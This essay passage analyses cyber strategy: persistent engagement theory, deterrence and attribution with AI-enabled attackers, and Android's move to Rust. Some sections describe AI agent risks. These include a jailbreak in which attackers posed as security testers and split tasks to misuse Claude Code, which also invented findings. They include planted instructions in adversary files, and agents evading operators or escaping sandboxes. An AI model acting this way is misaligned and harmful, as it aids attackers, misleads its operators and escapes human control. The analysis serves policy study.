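The doctrine rests on cyber persistence theory, which Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) starts from the fact that networks connect across borders. An army has to cross territory to reach a rival, but rival states' hackers can reach each other's networks at any time, a condition the paper calls "constant contact". The technology also has many weaknesses and keeps changing, so no target stays the same and no advantage lasts. States therefore always have a reason to look for openings in other networks and to close their own.

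*Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, a National Interest article by the people who developed the theory, concludes that security depends on holding the initiative. A state has to anticipate how others will exploit its weaknesses while keeping the ability to exploit theirs. Slides on the theory from the research firm NSI (2023) describe a purely defensive state as defending "only in the moment", because blocking attacks does little to reduce what the adversary can do next.

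That is true of blocking attacks one at a time, but less true of hardening that removes a whole class of flaws. The theory is most persuasive where such hardening isn't possible, for example when intruders use stolen passwords.

Persistent engagement also differs from deterrence because a state that follows it expects attacks to continue and tries to make them less useful. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, would reserve deterrence for cyber operations as harmful as an armed attack. Such operations are rare, and the threat of military retaliation appears to prevent them. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that deterrence has failed against smaller operations whose effects add up, such as China's theft of data on the F-35 fighter. The theory's term for these operations, quoted in a War on the Rocks book review, is "cyber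 faits accomplis", meaning limited gains that one state takes at another's expense.

### How rivals might learn limits

If every state keeps operating in the others' networks, the operations could escalate into war. Fischerkeller and Harknett think this is unlikely. They adapt the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of "agreed battle", a conflict in which both sides accept limits without necessarily discussing them. In their version, "agreed competition", states spy, steal and disrupt but keep the effects below those of an armed attack.

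They give two main reasons for states to respect this ceiling. A destructive cyberwar would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. It would also allow the victim to respond with conventional weapons, since the UN Charter permits self-defense against armed attack. States therefore compete by reaching more systems, and by using or affecting more third parties' systems, instead of causing more destruction.

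Supporters of this view expect states to develop limits on cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict through practice. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) draws on Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining, in which rivals coordinate through their actions. North Korea, for example, steals money online to offset sanctions, and the United States tries to stop it. Tampering with the records that give a currency its value could undermine the whole financial system, and neither side appears to do it. Fischerkeller and Harknett interpret this as a limit the two states settled on without negotiating. But North Korea may avoid tampering because it would make the money it steals worthless.

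Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that a state losing too much power through cyber competition might turn to war, so a state that is winning should show restraint.

### From the 2018 vision to the 2026 strategy

The theory and the doctrine developed together. Harknett was a scholar in residence at Cyber Command when he worked on an article that, according to Lawfare, foreshadowed the command's new strategy. That strategy, which Cyber Command published as its "vision" in April 2018, combined greater resilience at home with defending forward. As Fischerkeller and Harknett summarize it, the command expected many adversaries to shift resources to their own defense and attack less.

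General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, explained the idea by saying that "the adversary never rests, so why would we ever rest". Pomerleau (2018), in *Department of Defense unveils new cyber strategy*, reports that he talked about both getting into adversaries' networks and acting abroad to learn what they were doing. Those activities carry different risks. Watching an attacker prepare can give companies at home time to patch, with much less danger of provoking anyone than disabling the attacker's servers would carry.

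The Department of Defense (2018) adopted the approach in September, promising to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". It continued to rely on deterrence against attacks that amount to a use of force, and also planned to harden military networks and critical infrastructure. The department reported in its *DoD 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) that it had carried out a significant number of operations under this policy.

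The White House released a new national cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that it includes incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. The law firm Mayer Brown sees a more aggressive form of deterrence in the strategy (*Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America*, 2026). Defending forward, which its theorists had distinguished from deterrence, has therefore become partly a means of deterrence. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials also previewed a new military cyber strategy that would emphasize offensive operations and AI.

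### What the operations achieved

Governments keep most such operations secret, so the public evidence is thin. Around the US midterm elections in November 2018, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had tried to influence American voters through social media. US officials told reporters that the outage covered election day and about a day afterward. In the fall of 2020, the command sent false settings to computers infected with TrickBot, a network that criminals used to deliver ransomware, so that the machines lost contact with their controllers. Microsoft separately acted against TrickBot's servers in October and reported disabling most of those it had identified. The operators rebuilt, and TrickBot was still active in 2021.

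A short interruption can be enough when the threat is tied to a specific date, such as an election. Against a criminal business that operates all year, it may only cause a delay. In both cases, the main public measurements came from organizations that took part, and they covered the interruption itself but not how many attacks it prevented.

The effects of military cyber operations are similarly hard to measure. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, discuss Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 US campaign against the Islamic State group's online infrastructure, and a recent US operation in Venezuela, when Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived. The power cut required exact timing, but it supported a special forces raid and did not decide the outcome. According to the paper, there is also no accepted way to compare cyber effects with physical ones.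 Officials would record a six-hour power cut as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage", though both have economic costs. Neither operation tests whether repeated contact below the level of armed conflict makes rivals attack less.

### Healey and Snyder's critique

Critics warned of the risks from the beginning. A 2018 commentary in The Cipher Brief accepted Cyber Command's account of the problem but complained that the command's vision ignored many dangers, including the risks of operating on systems in friendly countries. The Cato Institute published an argument for restraint, under which the United States would avoid preemptive strikes on great powers, share intelligence and repair vulnerabilities.

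In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) accept that disruption may stop some operations but doubt that it leads to stability. They call a system stable if a disturbance sets off a reaction that corrects it, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. Rival states can reach such a balance when a dollar spent on defense more than offsets a dollar spent on attack, because neither then gains by pushing further, but Healey and Snyder see nothing like this in cyberspace.

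Tacit bargaining needs rivals who roughly agree on what they are bargaining about. Without that agreement, each operation can provoke a stronger one. Healey and Snyder argue that the main powers do not agree. They think Russia's leaders feel safer when the West is unstable, China's leaders want foreign technology and a credible threat to US infrastructure, and the United States is unwilling to give up its advantages. Each side tends to see its own operations as acceptable and the other's as violations. US intelligence agencies judged that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly in retaliation, because he believed that Washington had directed the Panama Papers leak and the exposure of Russian doping, although in the American view it had directed neither.

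They also distinguish competition in which each side wants a share from competition in which each side wants to dominate. Persistence theory assumes something close to the first. But the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". That goal conflicts with the doctrine itself, because Fischerkeller and Harknett had called for a state that gained a lasting advantage to show restraint.

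Healey and Snyder also see no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years, and they think the consequences of attacks keep getting worse. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no case in which an adversary backed down. Chinese theft of trade secrets fell after political pressure, one of the steepest declines Healey and Snyder know of. Their conclusion is close to the case for prevention. If constant contact results from a lack of defensible borders, they argue, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back.

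### What would count as success

Fischerkeller and Harknett had already addressed these objections, including fears of escalation, in earlier work. In 2018 they argued that the reasons to stay below the level of armed attack would remain even if the United States took a more active role. They also expected adversaries to respond at first with conspicuous operations meant to frighten Washington into stopping, and advised policymakers not to lose their resolve. In 2019 they added that rivals need not agree at the start on which operations are legitimate.

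These answers address the risk of a slide into war better than they address the lack of results. The absence of a major cyberwar fits their theory, but also fits other explanations. Healey and Snyder point out that great powers have avoided direct war for decades, so cyberspace may be calm only because relations in general have been calm. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) likewise argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure under some political conditions and help spark a conflict under others. If so, a decade without a major cyberwar would be weak evidence of how these operations would affect a crisis.

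Rising attacks are also hard to interpret. In 2021, Fischerkeller and Harknett cited the growing frequency and scale of hostile operations as proof that deterrence had failed. By that standard, persistent engagement would be failing too. They could reply that their approach had never been fully tried, because Washington still made deterrence the center of its national strategy, or that attacks would have grown even faster without persistent engagement. Healey and Snyder give no count of attacks that would settle this, and nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been otherwise.

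A fair test would therefore need targets set in advance. In 2018, Healey asked for criteria and a timetable for judging whether the policy was working, along with signs that would show it was not. Cyber Command could record how long each disruption lasted, what the group did after recovering, and whether similar groups that it left alone attacked more. It could also check whether adversaries moved people and money from attack to defense, as it originally predicted. Stopping one operation is the easiest success to show. Fewer or less severe attacks would be stronger evidence, and shared limits that held through a crisis would be the best evidence for the theory itself.

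### Whether the doctrine needs autonomous AI

Human teams have run persistent engagement so far. An organization can operate continuously by working in shifts, just as Norwell could hire a night administrator, so persistent engagement does not by itself require an autonomous agent.

The better argument for AI is scale. Suppose each disruption stops a criminal group for two weeks. One operation a year would reduce the group's active time by about 4%, and halving that time would take 13. Doing this to 100 groups would take 1,300 operations a year, even if the criminals never learned to recover faster. Bahrami and colleagues list the human limits on such an effort: how quickly analysts can study targets, how quickly operators can build tools, how many campaigns a team can run at once, and how soon it can replace a tool that the enemy has discovered. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*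 cites research finding that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, as prepared resources ran out.

Speed matters too, but mostly after an opponent has begun to act. Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in its operations in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before. It justified the request by the need to respond faster than people can alone, according to budget documents quoted in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). That need supports automating some responses, but people can plan a disruption beforehand at their own pace.

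Much of the extra scale could come from AI services. One service could sort the data that analysts have collected about a hostile group, and another could check whether a planned operation might affect a hospital that uses the same servers. Even in a campaign with no end point, each task would end with a report, and a commander would decide whether to act.

The US military is also exploring agents. In its strategy, the White House promises agentic AI that can "securely scale network defense and disruption". Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that an Army task force has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) describes documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. For now, Army agents work under human supervision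 and commanders decide which risks to leave to them, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* (2026). The head of Army Cyber Command says his staff are constantly refining that oversight, Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, West Point researchers Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to secure, understand and govern them. If a person has to check every action, the agent loses its speed advantage, but if checks are too rare, errors build up unnoticed. For offensive operations, they recommend that people direct the mission and agents carry out parts of it. One of their reasons is that agents could not sustain multi-stage attacks, a finding for which they cite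 models such as GPT-5.2 Codex. That reason is already out of date because the newer Mythos Preview can sustain such attacks, and better agents make the problem of control more urgent.

Agents are especially hard to control in foreign networks. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a design rule against giving an agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at once. An agent sent to disrupt an adversary would probably have all three, because it would carry details of its mission, read files that the adversary can write, and be able to damage systems. The adversary could plant instructions in those files to try to redirect it.

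*When AI Runs the Operations* takes concerns from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's study of highly autonomous attackers and applies them to a state's own agents. Such an agent might drift from its objective, fall under an adversary's influence or interact unexpectedly with other agents. The skills that help it survive an enemy's defenses would also help it evade its operators. The gravest danger is that a nuclear power might mistake a stray operation for an attack on its command systems. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that fully automated attacks could make it harder for people to de-escalate.

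Loss of control would also make it harder for rivals to learn limits from each other's behavior, which is supposed to keep persistent engagement stable. They can learn those limits only if the behavior reflects what their leaders intend. If an American software agent spread beyond its target, Beijing or Moscow would probably see this as a deliberate change in policy and might respond.

Just Security calls a complete ban on such agents unrealistic and proposes that states agree to keep them away from nuclear command systems. In the United States, senior officials would have to authorize each high-risk operation after a written risk assessment. An agent with a named target, a short list of permitted actions and an expiry time could work under those rules. An agent with a standing order to disrupt hostile hackers wherever it found them would be harder to authorize, because officials could not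 assess the risk to targets it had not yet chosen.

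## Whether deterrence and attribution can restrain AI-enabled attackers

Under persistent engagement, defenders assume that attackers will keep trying. Deterrence is meant to dissuade attackers by convincing them that they would lose more from an attack than they would gain. If it worked reliably, companies like Norwell could get by with less hardening and response, and a defensive agent's degree of autonomy would matter less. Deterrence has a mixed record against human attackers, and AI changes both the cost of an attack and the evidence it leaves.

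### Four ways to discourage an attack

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes four ways to discourage attackers: denial, punishment, entanglement and norms.

Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed or less rewarding. Patching Norwell's server would make it harder to break into. Storing backups out of an intruder's reach would make extortion less profitable, because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay a ransom. Nye expects good defenses to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but not every operation by a major power's intelligence agencies.

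*Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), Martin Libicki's monograph for RAND, ranks the possible punishments for a cyberattack from diplomatic and economic measures, through cyberattack and physical force, to nuclear weapons. Libicki concentrates on retaliation in kind and finds it much weaker than nuclear deterrence. A government can't be sure what its counterattack will do to an unfamiliar system, and the counterattack may show the other side which flaws to repair. Bahrami and colleagues point out that announcing a cyber weapon in advance also lets the target patch against it.

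Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, because the two sides depend on each other. In Nye's example, China's army urged the government in 2009 to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank warned that the sale would be costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese cyberattack on the US power grid would similarly hurt China by damaging an economy it trades with.

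Norms can deter attackers because breaking them damages the attacker's reputation. Nye doubts that states could ban cyber weapons, since the same program can serve legitimate or malicious purposes and a state could quickly rebuild a stockpile. He is more hopeful about taboos against attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime.

Denial and entanglement can work even if nobody learns who attacked, but norms, like punishment, need some degree of attribution.

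### The attacker's calculation

For an attacker who cares only about money, an attempt is worthwhile if:

*pB* − *C* > *aS*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* the gain from success, *C* the cost of the attempt, *a* the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and *S* the penalty. Denial lowers *p* or *B*, or raises *C*. Entanglement lowers *B*, and norms add to *S*. Nye later suggested in *Deterrence in cyberspace*, published in The Strategist, that persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs.

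Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of bringing in $1,000,000, so each attempt is worth $20,000 on average. If an attempt costs $5,000, the expected penalty *aS* must reach $15,000 to deter it. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the expected penalty must reach $19,950.

| | $5,000 per attempt | $50 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty needed to deter | $15,000 | $19,950 |
| Attempts on a budget of $100,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
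| Average number of successes | 0.4 | 40 |
| Smallest gain worth pursuing if there is no penalty | $250,000 | $2,500 |
| Success rate below which the $1,000,000 attack loses money | 0.5% | 0.005% |

The penalty needed to deter this attack rises by only a third, so a government that could already impose an expected penalty of $20,000 per attempt would still deter it. The number of attempts a group can make changes far more. Skilled labor used to limit it, but with agents doing most of the work, the main limits are computing power and access to models.

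Smaller victims also become worth attacking. If Norwell would pay a $100,000 ransom, an attempt with a 2% chance of success is worth $2,000 on average. The attempt is therefore unprofitable if it costs $5,000 but profitable if it costs $50.

Denial deters attackers much less when attempts are cheap and carry no penalty. Defenders would have to push the chance of success below one in 20,000 to make the million-dollar attack unprofitable. But hardening still protects the victim. Cutting the chance of success from 2% to 0.02% would prevent 99% of the breaches, even though the attacker would still average $150 in profit per attempt and have no reason to stop.

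The penalty also has to grow as identification becomes less likely. If only 1% of attempts lead to punishment, deterring the $50 attack takes a penalty of about $2 million. Libicki warns that rare, severe punishments tend to look disproportionate and lose legitimacy. In the inequality, doubling the penalty makes up for halving the chance of being caught, but real offenders may not weigh the two equally. Libicki quotes the economist Gary Becker, who described a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment affects crime more than the severity of punishment does.

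Running many attacks gives investigators more chances to identify the attacker. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, the total risk is 2% over 20 attacks and 86% over 2,000. But to deter the attacker, a single prison sentence would have to outweigh the profits of the whole campaign.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, as Nye emphasizes. Attackers who wrongly think nobody can trace them will ignore a real threat, while those who overestimate the investigators may hold back even when they couldn't be traced.

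### How investigators identify an attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical level, investigators establish how the intrusion happened, mostly from technical traces. At the operational level, they establish what the attack consisted of, including its overall design and the attacker's profile. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

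At Norwell, the tactical evidence would include the overlong file name and the stolen password. If other freight companies had received the same ransom note from the same servers, investigators might conclude at the operational level that one criminal group was behind all the attacks. Whether a government had hired or protected the group would be a strategic question. Rid and Buchanan expect political questions to be harder to answer with certainty than technical ones, because the answers rely more on judgment. They also note that the damage often determines an investigation's budget, which puts small victims at a disadvantage.

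Early attributions can be wrong. Nye recounts that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Even a correct attribution may be hard to defend in public. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government blamed North Korea but at first withheld much of its evidence, and many technical experts were skeptical. Their doubts eased after a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source.

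Blagden, of the University of Exeter, argues that the threat of retaliation can still deter anonymous attackers, especially those who use coercion, meaning they harm a victim to change its behavior. An attacker who wants a concession has to make a demand, which gives a clue to who benefits. A ransomware gang likewise has to arrange payment, whereas a spy doesn't need to contact the victim.

A victim can penalize an attacker without identifying them. Nye notes that the victim can publish the attacker's code so that software makers repair the flaw it used, which is a serious loss if the attacker spent heavily on a zero-day. The loss is smaller if AI can find a replacement cheaply.

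### What AI does to the evidence

Libicki lists clues that separate government hackers from private ones. Government hackers are more likely to have several new exploits, work methodically across many targets, and operate around the clock. When a campaign repeats the same methods on a large scale, investigators can limit the search to states big enough to employ that many people. AI weakens these clues, because a small criminal group with capable agents can also operate around the clock and attack many targets with the same methods.

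Tools and code may also become less useful for identifying attackers. If many groups use the same public hacking tools, finding one of them on Norwell's server gives investigators little evidence of who put it there. Investigators can recognize programmers' habits in their code, but two groups that get their code from the same AI model may leave similar traces.

False traces were a problem before AI. Libicki points out that a stronger threat of retaliation gives a state's enemies more reason to frame it. AI could make framing easier by writing code comments in another language, imitating a known group's methods or keeping to that group's working hours. Libicki considers punishing an innocent state a worse error than letting a guilty one go, because wrongful retaliation can create a new enemy.

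AI also creates a new source of evidence, because an attacker who uses a commercial model sends instructions and stolen material through the provider's computers. The provider may see account details and the planning of the whole attack, while each victim sees only its own part. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) connects one automated campaign to earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz", and the targets included military intelligence in Ukraine and other European countries. The choice of targets and the match with earlier operations are better evidence than the handle, which is easy to fake.

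This source is unavailable if attackers run a downloadable model on their own machines. Identification can also come late, as it did after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Late identification may still support an arrest or sanctions, but it can't help defenders decide what to do while the intruder is inside.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case based on a provider's records, a largely automated campaign in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

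The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, then gave the tasks to several copies of Claude. These copies searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. An operator who spent ten minutes on each such decision could make 48 in an eight-hour day. In the inequality, this fall in labor cost lowers *C*.

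The hackers mostly used publicly available tools, so their tools alone would have revealed little about them. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. More capable models would need less checking.

Anthropic called the operators a Chinese state-sponsored group. US senators Hassan and Ernst quote the company as making this attribution "with high confidence". In Rid and Buchanan's terms, Anthropic explained in detail how the campaign worked and what it consisted of, but published little evidence of who was behind it. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their machines, so that other organizations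 can check whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic's full report has none. CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so outsiders had no earlier record to compare with this campaign. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made accusations without evidence.

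Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold evidence, because publishing it could teach attackers what to hide. But a government that wanted to punish China would need evidence to show its allies and the public. Anthropic didn't need to prove that a state was responsible before it notified affected organizations and closed the accounts it identified over ten days. Closing the accounts was a form of denial because it took away the attackers' main tool, though they could still open new accounts or switch to another model.

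### Pressure on China and its limits elsewhere

The clearest evidence that political pressure can reduce cyberattacks comes from US relations with China between 2013 and 2015. American officials had long complained that China stole trade secrets to help its companies. The United States distinguished this from ordinary spying, but China did not. According to Healey and Snyder, President Obama's national security adviser said in 2013 that the issue had become a concern at every level of the two governments' talks.

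In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing intellectual property. At first this seemed to backfire, because China boycotted a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, Washington signaled that it was considering economic sanctions. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft for commercial advantage.

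Nye, writing soon afterward, was sure that China had changed its official position but less sure that it had changed its behavior. Healey and Snyder are more confident that it had, citing reports of a drastic reduction in these operations from the former US officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin and the security company FireEye.

Some of the fall may reflect better concealment, which Libicki expects from attackers who face a credible threat. Still, several conditions favored deterrence in this case. The United States made a specific demand, could name individual officers, and was dealing with a trading partner that had a lot to lose. It also did not need to identify every intruder, because it could hold Beijing responsible for a pattern of intrusions. The 2025 campaign suggests that pressure did not end Chinese espionage against companies, but it doesn't prove a breach of the agreement, which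 covered only theft for commercial advantage.

North Korea has much less to lose. Sanctions, the usual penalty, are already in place and are one of its reasons for stealing. Nye observes that the country has few ties to the world economy, so entanglement can do little to deter it. Better attribution would not solve this. The United States publicly named North Korea after the Sony attack, but identifying an attacker helps only if the attacker fears a further penalty. In the inequality, *a* may be high while the additional *S* is small. Defenders are left mostly with denial, such as making theft harder or freezing stolen money before anyone can spend it.

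The criminals who attack Norwell are somewhere in between. Those who live in or travel to countries that cooperate with US police risk prison. Others may have a government that ignores their crimes as long as the victims are foreign. Governments usually hold a state accountable for actions from its territory, although *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* notes that they dispute the exceptions. Pressure on a gang's host state may be more effective than threats against members whose names nobody knows.

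### When nobody intended the attack

Every version of deterrence discussed so far assumes that someone decides to attack. An AI agent might break into another company's network because its operator gave it a careless instruction, or because it pursued its task in a way the operator had forbidden. In either case, nobody would have weighed the gain against the penalty. An agent has no money or freedom to lose, and it can't be relied on to respond to threats as a person would.

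Unintended attacks are older than AI agents. Libicki mentions the Morris worm of 1988, which spread much faster than its author intended because of one wrong setting. He also writes that leaders can have trouble supervising their hackers and may not understand the hackers' explanation when something goes wrong. AI agents make this worse, because even the operator may not know why an agent acted as it did.

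If a state's AI agent accidentally caused damage during an espionage operation, the government would have to admit to the espionage to explain what had happened. The victim would have no good way to tell a real accident from a false claim of malfunction, and such claims could become common. Libicki recommends diplomacy and explicit communication in cases of error, instead of retaliation based on assumptions. The rules that Just Security proposes for military agents would help, because a written authorization would show what officials had approved.

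For private operators, liability is more promising than threats of retaliation. A liable operator has to pay for the harm its agent causes, even if nobody intended it. The penalty still does not deter the agent, but the operator can act beforehand by choosing a safer design, limiting the agent's permissions or not using it.

Suppose a software company uses an agent to test its own products for flaws. Without precautions, the agent has a 2% chance of escaping the test environment and doing $5,000,000 of damage to others. A properly sealed environment costs $20,000 and reduces the chance to 0.1%. Expected damage falls from $100,000 to $5,000, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But if the company pays nothing for harm to outsiders, it saves $20,000 by skipping the precaution.

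If the company is fully liable and victims always trace the agent, the precaution saves it $95,000 in expected payments. If victims trace the agent half the time, the precaution saves $47,500, which is still more than it costs. If they trace it a fifth of the time, the saving is $19,000 and the company is slightly better off taking the risk. Liability therefore also depends on attribution, although it can work with less attribution when precautions are cheap.

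Tracing an agent to its operator is often easier than establishing a government's motives. A provider's logs may record which account ran the agent and what instructions it received. But the account holder may not be the only one responsible. The model's developer might have ignored a known fault, or another company might have sold the agent with unsafe default settings. Courts or legislators would have to divide responsibility among them, preferably giving most of it to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

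Liability can also encourage concealment, because an operator that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep few records. The law would therefore probably have to require logs and prompt reporting. Nye recommends accurate reporting of attacks because insurers need the data to price risky practices. If insurers charged more for agents with broad permissions, operators would pay for the risk in advance. Insurance would also help victims when the operator could not pay for the damage.

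Threats of military retaliation could weaken cyber defenses. Libicki warns that if a government treats cyberattacks as acts of war, the owners of critical infrastructure may escape liability to third parties and have less reason to invest in security.

Liability does little to deter deliberate attackers beyond the courts' reach. A ransomware gang already accepts the risk of prison, so a civil judgment would add almost no deterrence, and North Korea would not pay one. Liability can influence companies that have assets, customers and a reason to obey the law, which include most AI developers and many businesses that use their agents.

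If Norwell's defensive agent followed an intruder into another company's server and deleted files there, Norwell could have to pay for the damage. Norwell therefore has a financial reason to confine the agent to its own network and keep the list of approved actions short.

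## How much of the attack surface memory-safe code removes

Threats and lawsuits leave many attackers free to keep trying, so defense depends heavily on how often they fail. Memory-safe languages are a useful test of prevention because Google has several years of data on them from Android. These languages stop a whole group of attacks from working, but they don't shrink the attack surface. Norwell's file server, for example, would still accept uploads from anyone.

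### Two memory errors

Norwell's intruder got in by uploading a file with an overlong name, which caused a buffer overflow. A computer's memory is like a row of numbered boxes, each holding one character. Suppose the file server reserves boxes 1 to 8 for the name of an uploaded file and uses boxes 9 to 12 to record which instructions the program should run next. The name "bill.pdf" has eight characters and fits. A twelve-character name also overwrites boxes 9 to 12, and an attacker can choose the last four characters so that the program jumps to instructions they want it to run. In C and C++, the programmer is generally responsible for checking the length.

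Programmers sometimes get length checks wrong. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old overflow that the model found in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The code copied data from the network into a 96-byte space but checked its length against a limit of 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes too many and take complete control of the server.

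A memory-safe language tracks each block's real size and checks accesses against it. In the example, the write to box 9 fails because the block ends at box 8, and the program stops or reports an error. An attacker might still be able to crash the server this way, but not take it over.

A bounds check does not catch a use-after-free. Suppose a server keeps a record of each logged-in customer, including whether that customer is an administrator. When a customer logs out, the server frees the record's memory block for reuse, but another part of the program still has the block's address. An attacker then uploads the text "administrator: yes", which the server stores in the same block. When the program uses the old address, it treats the attacker's text as a customer record. The access stays within a valid block, so the bounds check passes.

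Rust prevents this with rules about ownership. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the value. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code in which a borrower could outlast the owner. It also stops one part of the program from changing a value while another part is reading it. If the login session owned the customer record, code that kept using a borrowed address after logout would not compile. Java instead frees a block of memory only when the program can no longer reach it.

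The compiler checks code before release, without using any information about attackers. A memory-safe language is therefore a fixed control that needs no agent.

### Android's move to Rust

Google concentrated on writing new Android code in safer languages instead of rewriting all the old code, where people continued to find and fix flaws. If flaws last four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for open-source projects, and programmers add no new ones, about 22% of the original flaws remain after six years. Android's developers still add some C++, though less than they used to.

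*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. A share can also fall because other flaws become more common, but if their number stayed the same, a drop from 70% to 20% would mean about 89% fewer memory flaws.

The density of memory flaws fell much further. Google has found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, a ratio of about 5,000 to 1, which Vander Stoep reports as "more than 1000x".

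One flaw is a tiny sample, so Google may have been lucky. If it should have expected five or six, Rust's density would be about 1.1 per million lines, still around 900 times lower than that of C and C++. The comparison also favors Rust because researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. If all of Android's Rust were two years old and its flaws also lasted four years on average, people would have found only about 39% of them by now. After both corrections, Rust's density is still about 350 times lower. Android may also use Rust for different jobs than C and C++, which could narrow the gap further but probably not close it.

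In Google's comparison of everyday development, engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. The comparison covers only changes by Android's own platform developers, many of whom write both languages, and tracks those changes from 2023 to 2025 to see whether Rust's advantage fades as more people use it.

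These controls do not account for the type of work. Engineers may choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to tangled old ones, which would make Rust look better than it is. The controls also apply only to the rollback and review figures, so they do not confirm the thousandfold difference in flaws. Still, the results are good evidence against the common worry that safer code must slow developers down.

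AI makes the remaining old code more dangerous because it can find flaws that people have missed for years. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. If developers wait for old flaws to disappear gradually, attackers may find them first. Rewriting a large C or C++ program can take years, though AI services that translate C to Rust may shorten this.

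Developers can start with the code that reads data from untrusted sources. Vander Stoep notes that Chromium's developers have replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. The maker of Norwell's file server could start with the routine that handles the names of uploaded files.

### Unsafe blocks

Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" when they need to do things the compiler can't check, such as writing directly to a hardware device. Inside these blocks, the programmer is responsible for following some of Rust's rules. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as flawed as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google has found only one potential flaw in all of its Rust. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have so few flaws because they keep most of Rust's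 checks, are easy to isolate, and get extra attention from reviewers.

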